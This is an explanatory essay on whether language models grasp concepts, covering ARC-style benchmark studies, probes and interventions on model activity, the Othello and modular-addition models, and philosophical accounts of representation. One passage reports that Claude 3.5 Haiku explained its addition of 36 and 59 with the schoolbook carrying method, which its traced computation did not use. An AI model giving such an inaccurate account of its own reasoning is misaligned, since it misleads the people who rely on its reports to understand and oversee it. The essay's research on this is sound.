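Someone who has worked out the rule of a puzzle should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this with a method based on the research on potemkins. For each ARC task, a model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
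- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to one that could have produced it

Three leading closed models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) solved between 84% and 89% of 400 public ARC tasks in the ordinary format. On the five new uses, Gemini passed all five for 58% of the tasks and Claude for 38%, although their ordinary scores were similar. Kimi K2.5, an open model, had the lowest ordinary score of the five models but passed all five uses slightly more often than Claude.

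Some of the drop comes from requiring success on all five uses. A solver that was right 90% of the time on each use, and made mistakes at random, would pass all five on only 0.9⁵ = 59% of tasks. To see how much the variety of uses contributed, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed everything. One attempt at each of the five uses produced at least one failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for five attempts at a single use. Variety therefore exposed some extra failures, but many seem to have come from general unreliability.

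The researchers also examined cases where a model wrote a correct program for a rule but gave a wrong answer on another use of the rule. The program matched the wrong answer only 21% of the time, which they take as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a program that always follows the right rule cannot match a wrong answer, so one would expect a low figure given how they selected the cases. It would be more informative to know how often a model goes wrong after writing a correct program.

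On 50 new tasks the team made by hand, the models passed all five uses only 1% to 8% of the time. They were especially poor at rejecting wrong answers made by people, accepting 47% to 71% of them as correct. Such errors often come from a sensible but mistaken reading of the rule, so rejecting them requires a more exact grasp of the rule than spotting a randomly changed colour does. The team checked only that at least one person other than a task's author could solve it in the ordinary format. Without people's scores on all five uses, it is hard to judge how poor a score of 8% is. Most of the models also ran at a low reasoning setting and might have done better with more time.

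### A hundred tasks for each concept

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on it. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new tasks for the same 16 concepts, and checked 1,600 of these tasks by hand. Each task has three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open-weight models they tested, solved 63.5% of the test grids.

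| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|
| Center | 83% |
| Above and below | 73% |
| Order | 40% |
| Same and different | 36% |
| Count | 33% |

On the original ConceptARC, counting was the concept on which models did best compared with people. o3 scored 80% on counting and people scored 61%, while on same and different o3 scored 83% and people 68%. The new tasks used a different model and a different format, so the results don't establish that the model has the concept of a center but lacks those of number and sameness. The original counting tasks usually require a separate bar of the right length, while the new ones require the solver to draw coloured bars or stripes over the existing grid. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that this made counting harder, in which case the 33% score measures drawing as well as counting.

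The ten test grids give a better idea of how firmly a model grasps a rule. Qwen solved at least one grid on 93% of the tasks but all ten on only 23%, so on 70% it solved some grids and failed others. If it either had the rule or didn't, and always applied it correctly when it did, it would have solved all ten or none. It may have found a rule that works only for some grids, or found the right rule and made mistakes in applying it. We can't tell which from the scores alone, but the grids it got wrong might show it, since a partial rule should fail on the same kind of grid each time.

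Unclear examples probably explain only a few of the failures. For 69% of the tasks, at least one model solved each of the ten grids, though not necessarily the same model for each. The number of examples matters more. A much smaller model that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch solved all ten grids on 2% of the tasks after training on three examples per task, and on 58% after training on 24. Like the pigeons that saw more photographs, it needed varied examples to generalise.

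The team also compared Qwen's internal activity on different tasks. They measured how often the activity was more similar for two tasks that shared a label than for two that didn't, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. At the layer where the grouping was clearest, the figure was 73% for tasks with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 65% for tasks with the same concept. So the model groups tasks more by what the solver has to do than by the concepts the designers had in mind. This doesn't show that it lacks those concepts, because a person might well group the tasks the same way. It also doesn't show that the model uses the grouping to solve anything.

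### When the set-up changes the score

By contrast, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, has verified scores of about 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for two leading closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Mondorf and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so their results don't show how the strongest closed models would do on the new tasks. The high ARC-AGI-1 scores measure only whether the finished grids are correct, and a model can get a grid right with an unintended rule.

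The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, but the best AI score was below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. In September 2026 the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Both scores are for the same model, but they come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model each state of the game and passes on its moves. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score comes from a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

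The lower score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals. The higher one is more relevant to whether Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, just as a person's score with a notepad is a fairer measure of her reasoning than her score without one. This assumes that the extra features helped only with memory, not with reasoning. Either way, the missing 37% on the standard harness does not prove that Astra could not understand those games.

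### Unhuman routes to an answer

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that people who test language models are prone to two mistakes. One is to treat a failure as a lack of competence when something else about the task caused it. For example, something else may have caused GPT-4's trouble with reordered alphabets, and the stripes may have caused the failures in the new counting tasks. The other mistake is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem because people would not solve it that way.

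Their second point is a fair warning about the ConceptARC rules. A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths, and its answers are no worse for that. Beger and colleagues agree that unintended rules need not be incorrect. They say they wanted to know whether models reason with humanlike abstractions, because people had inferred this from high ARC scores. By that standard, a model fails if its rule isn't humanlike, even if the rule always works.

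Whether a model has a concept depends more on how far its rule extends than on how the rule is worded. In the task about the middle of a row, o3 described its method as returning the element at position n/2, rounded down, in a list of odd length n. In programming, positions start at 0, so in a row of five this is position 2, the third element. Few people would put it that way, but the rule picks out the middle of every such row, and the researchers counted it as the intended rule. Claude's rule about the second smallest digit works only when the colours happen to have the right codes.

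Even Claude's rule is not good evidence that it lacks the concept of a middle. The rule fitted every example it had seen, so Claude may have had the concept and settled on a different rule. The task's designers could test this by adding one more example, such as the row 8 1 5 with the answer 1. If a model then switched to the middle colour and kept to it in new rows, that would show it already had the concept available.

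## Looking for the concept inside the model

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines two networks that complete sentences about tourist attractions. Both answer "Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and to "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". One network uses the same internal process for every sentence about the tower. The other has memorised each sentence separately with its answer. An experimenter might tell them apart by testing new sentences, unless the second network had memorised those too. But if the experimenter could alter the process behind one answer, all the answers about the tower would change in the first network, and only that one would change in the second.

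Researchers can record every number in a language model's internal activity, alter any of them and run the model again. Nobody can do this precisely with a pigeon or a child.

### Reading a property off the activity

While a model processes text, each layer holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off these numbers. To build one for verbs, researchers run sentences through the model, record the numbers for each word and label each word as a verb or not. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a weight for each number and calculates

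score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where the x's are the recorded numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "verb". The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activity, and the score depends on how far the activity lies in that direction. If the probe is right about words in new sentences, the activity contains information about which words are verbs.

But the probe may have learned the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word one of 45 labels at random in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, so that "dog" might always be 12 and "run" always 31. The model would not have encoded these random labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising each word's label. They compared probes trained on the random labels with probes trained on real parts of speech, using ELMo, a language model from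 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The probe with 1,000 hidden units predicted nonsense labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

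*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74% on random labels, although the paper's other results suggested that the method added little of its own. A model has to keep track of which word it is reading, and that alone may make a random label for each word easy to learn.

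Recent work applies probes to more abstract concepts. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in *What are They Thinking?* (May 2026). They took sentences from old books and had GPT-4o write two new sentences modelled on each, one with the concept and one without. One pair for ambition was "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". GPT-4o labelled the sentences using the researchers' definitions, after its labels had matched human ones more than 90% of the time.

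In Llama-3-8B, the model the team describes in most detail, the probes scored well above chance at every layer except the first stage, where the model has only looked up the final token by itself. The probes must therefore have relied on how the model had combined the words. Probes with fewer than 80 weights, too few to memorise much, still did well. The team also wrote stories in which the concept appeared only in the two sentences that joined the paragraphs. In one story, the ambition probe's score rose as a character's plans became ambitious and fell again as the story moved on.

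These results show that something close to ambition can be read from the model's activity. They do not show that the model uses it.

### Changing the activity

An intervention changes a model's internal activity to test whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein give a simple example. After "I ate these", a model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". Suppose a probe has found a direction in the model's activity that separates plural from singular. Researchers can shift the activity for "these" towards the singular and see whether "apple" becomes more likely. If it does, the model was using the information the probe detected.

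Researchers can also delete a direction and see whether the model gets worse. If it doesn't, the model may still need the information, which it could be getting from a second copy elsewhere. According to the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026), deleting a single direction "is not a necessity test".

A successful intervention also needs careful interpretation. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break down the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and only that bridge produced its strongest responses. When the researchers held the feature's activity at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature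 can make the model talk about the bridge. But the feature never reaches that level in ordinary use, so smaller changes would be better evidence of what it normally does.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's use of a property and a probe's ability to read it develop during training. They used probes to find directions for 12 properties, such as parts of speech and types of name, in two small models at 19 points in training. They then measured how sensitive the model's prediction errors were to small changes along those directions, compared with random directions and control tasks. For 11 of the 12 properties in one model and 9 in the other, this sensitivity reached its first clear peak before the probe's score rose most steeply. For some properties, the probe's score then stayed high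 even as the model's predictions became less sensitive to the property.

### A board the model never saw

In the best-known study to combine probes with interventions, which dates from 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello (described in Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

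The model's training data contained only the names of squares, such as E3 and D3, with no board or rules. It learned to produce legal moves nearly every time, even after an opening that the researchers had kept out of that data.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activity. Linear probes for black, white and empty did badly, but more powerful probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that such a probe might have read only the list of moves from the model's activity, then computed the board using rules of Othello that the probe itself had learned. Two later findings make this unlikely.

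Linear probes could read the whole board almost perfectly when Neel Nanda and colleagues asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. It makes sense for the model to store the board this way, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

Both teams also altered the model's internal activity to match a board on which a disc had a different colour or had never been played. The model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. It could do this even for positions that no legal game could produce, so it could not have been recalling a similar game.

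Beckmann and Queloz also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so a plot of them looks like the board. Gallistel's definition of representation requires that the structure inside a system match the structure of what it represents, and that the system use this match. The interventions show that the model meets this requirement for the contents of the squares, but nobody has shown that it uses the map-like arrangement. Li and colleagues saw a weaker version of the arrangement even in a control with random numbers, so some of it may come from the probing.

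Even in this simple game, the model seems to rely less on its representation of the board near the end, when few squares are left. Work by Lin and colleagues in 2024 suggests that it uses thousands of narrow rules to choose a move based on the board. It may therefore represent the board well without having a single general rule for what makes a move legal.

### Adding by turning

Number is a better test case because Gallistel's criterion for it is unusually definite. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer model on addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13.

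At first the model memorised the sums in its training set and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it got nearly all the new sums right. Its training penalised large weights, which favours a compact method over a long list of answers. The researchers disabled parts of the model at different stages and found that a general method had formed gradually while the model still relied on memory. The model got better at new sums as the memorised answers faded.

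The method treats each number n as a turn through n/113 of a circle. The number 55 becomes a turn of 175.2° and 71 a turn of 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. The model never has to subtract 113, because a full turn brings it back to the start. It combines the angles A and B using the standard formulas:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

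sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The model then scores every possible answer by subtracting that answer's angle and taking the cosine of the angle that remains. The right answer leaves 0° and scores 1. But the wrong answer 12 leaves only 3.2° and scores 0.998, so a single circle hardly distinguishes them. The model therefore uses five circles, and the numbers go round each one at a different speed. The table shows how this works with three speeds chosen for illustration.

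| Possible answer | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.443 | 2.44 |
| 69 | −1.000 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.85 |

The fast circle separates 13 from 12, and the slow circle rules out 69, which the second circle can hardly tell from 13.

Gallistel proposed his criterion for animals, but both of its questions also apply to this model. The first is whether it calculates with its representations, and it clearly does. Combining two turns mirrors adding two numbers, the result determines the answer, and the method works for new sums. This is much better evidence than anyone has for pigeons, which might succeed at subtraction tasks by learning which key is rewarded.

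The model does not represent how many items there are, whatever the items, because it has never encountered a set of anything. Its training doesn't even determine which symbol stands for one. If you replace every number with its double, modulo 113, all the sums remain true. For example, 55 + 71 = 13 becomes 110 + 29 = 26. As with the circle of colours, the relations alone don't determine what the symbols are about. Unlike numbers on jerseys, this model's symbols are used in calculations but don't label anything.

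### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model has read numerals in text about sheep, prices and dates, so it may do better on the second question. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models arrange numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A number's position along the helix gives its size, and its position around the helix gives a remainder. For instance, on a coil that turns once every ten numbers, all the numbers ending in 6 line up.

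In the model they studied most closely, layers 14 to 18 combined the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turned that into an answer. They used interventions to find which layers mattered most. The results are good evidence that the model calculates the sum as a helix, but weaker evidence about how it adds the numbers, since several methods of adding could produce a result that lies on a helix.

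In the same year, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the first path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, the sum must be 95, the only one that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The training text explains this method many times, but the trace did not show the model using it.

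Šekrst counts a report as evidence for a state only if the state helped to produce the report. By that standard, this explanation is not evidence of how the model added. It is a potemkin in reverse, because the model gets the sum right but describes a procedure it did not use. If describing a method and using it depend on separate mechanisms, it is less surprising that models sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it. But this was one model answering without written working, and a model that first writes out the steps may actually carry the 1.

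The trace is also useful because a behavioural test of this sum would be nearly worthless. There are only 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, and the training text probably contains most of their sums, so a correct answer could come from memory. The trace shows the model building the answer from parts. The path for the last digit does look like a memorised table of digit pairs, but children who add by carrying also rely on memorised sums such as 6 + 9.

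So the model meets Gallistel's requirement to calculate, at least for small sums. There is also some evidence that its representations apply beyond sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in other kinds of text, such as journal citations where the year depends on the volume number. This resembles a transfer test, but the inputs are still numerals. A closer test would be to give the model a list of seven different fruits and check whether its activity matches its activity for "7". Researchers could then change that activity to the pattern for "8" and ask the model how many fruits were listed.

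### Three philosophical readings

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three levels of understanding in language models:

- Conceptual understanding: a single feature connects the many ways in which a thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- Understanding of the state of the world: the model connects features into facts and can update them, as the Othello model does with its board.
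- Principled understanding: a compact mechanism replaces a list of memorised facts, as turning round a circle replaces a table of sums.

They argue that the higher levels exist alongside memorised fragments and shortcuts, so one should ask which mechanism handles a given task rather than whether the model understands in general. That seems right, but it is odd to put the circular adder at the top of the scale when it can only add. The desert ant adds up its steps just as faithfully, and few people would say it understands the principles of geometry.

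Goldstein and Levinstein don't propose a new standard. They collect five conditions from existing theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them:

- The internal states carry information about the world.
- The states affect what the system does.
- The system reasons with them in familiar ways.
- Their structure mirrors what they represent.
- A process of selection, such as evolution or training, produced them.

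They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, though it remains open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, much as a plant that rations its starch seems to meet Gallistel's. Their evidence for different conditions also often comes from different systems. For example, interventions on the Othello model support the second condition, while the evidence for the fourth includes GPT-3's ability to match colour words to colours. The case would be stronger if they showed that a single representation in one model met all five conditions.

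Budding asks whether language models have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a common internal cause produces all the behaviour the rule covers, even though the rule isn't written down in the system. Davies thought neural networks could not meet this condition, because they represent the same word by different activity in different contexts. Budding replies that similar activity is enough if it leads to the same processing.

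Her evidence comes from 2022 work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model's weights to change single facts. After they changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, the model also gave the new location when they worded the question differently. Its output even placed the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. The edit left most unrelated facts unchanged. The model therefore behaved largely like the first of Budding's two networks.

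She adds several cautions. Some edits failed to spread to related questions, and others spread too far. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other parts of the model worked about as well as edits where Meng's method had located the fact, so the common cause may exist somewhere other than where the researchers thought. Tacit knowledge also falls short of having a concept, because a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to state it.

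### Labels, uses and parts

Researchers decide what to call the things they find inside a model. Wang and colleagues rightly describe the directions their probes find as "operational definitions" of concepts. The ambition probe learned whatever distinguished one set of GPT-4o's sentences from another, which might be large targets or talk of success. Sparse autoencoders don't start from a list of concepts, but someone still has to name each feature by looking at what activates it. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen's activity grouped puzzles more by operation than by concept, but the researchers supplied both sets of labels.

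The remedy is to test the probe on cases that separate the concept from whatever usually goes with it, as worked for pigeons sorting engravings of birds and mammals. A probe for ambition should respond to a description of a boy determined to become the best whistler in his village, but not to one of an heiress who makes a million by accident.

A correctly named direction may still be nominal in Gallistel's sense. Suppose a direction is active whenever a text mentions three things, and shifting it makes the model write "four" instead of "three". The model uses the direction, but only as a label for choosing a word. It would be more informative to test whether, after the shift, the model also says that three chairs are too few and that two more would make six. The edit that moved the Eiffel Tower was persuasive because the model then also described the Brandenburg Gate as being in view. If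 a concept's role among other concepts is part of what it is, tests should look for effects of this kind.

Researchers may also find many partial mechanisms where they expected one concept. Claude had one path for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models they studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple patterns that each make certain answers more likely. This doesn't show that the models lack a concept of number. People also rely on a rough sense of quantity, a memorised table of sums and a counting routine, and brain scientists may never find a single place in the brain that brings these together.

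Whether the parts work together matters more. Suppose a model compares numbers, adds them and counts items in a list, and researchers change its representation of seven while it is adding. If only its sums change, it has something like a separate representation of seven for each task, as Budding's second network has a separate representation of the Eiffel Tower for each sentence. If the same change also affects its comparisons and counting in the way arithmetic predicts, that would be a good reason to say it has one concept of seven.
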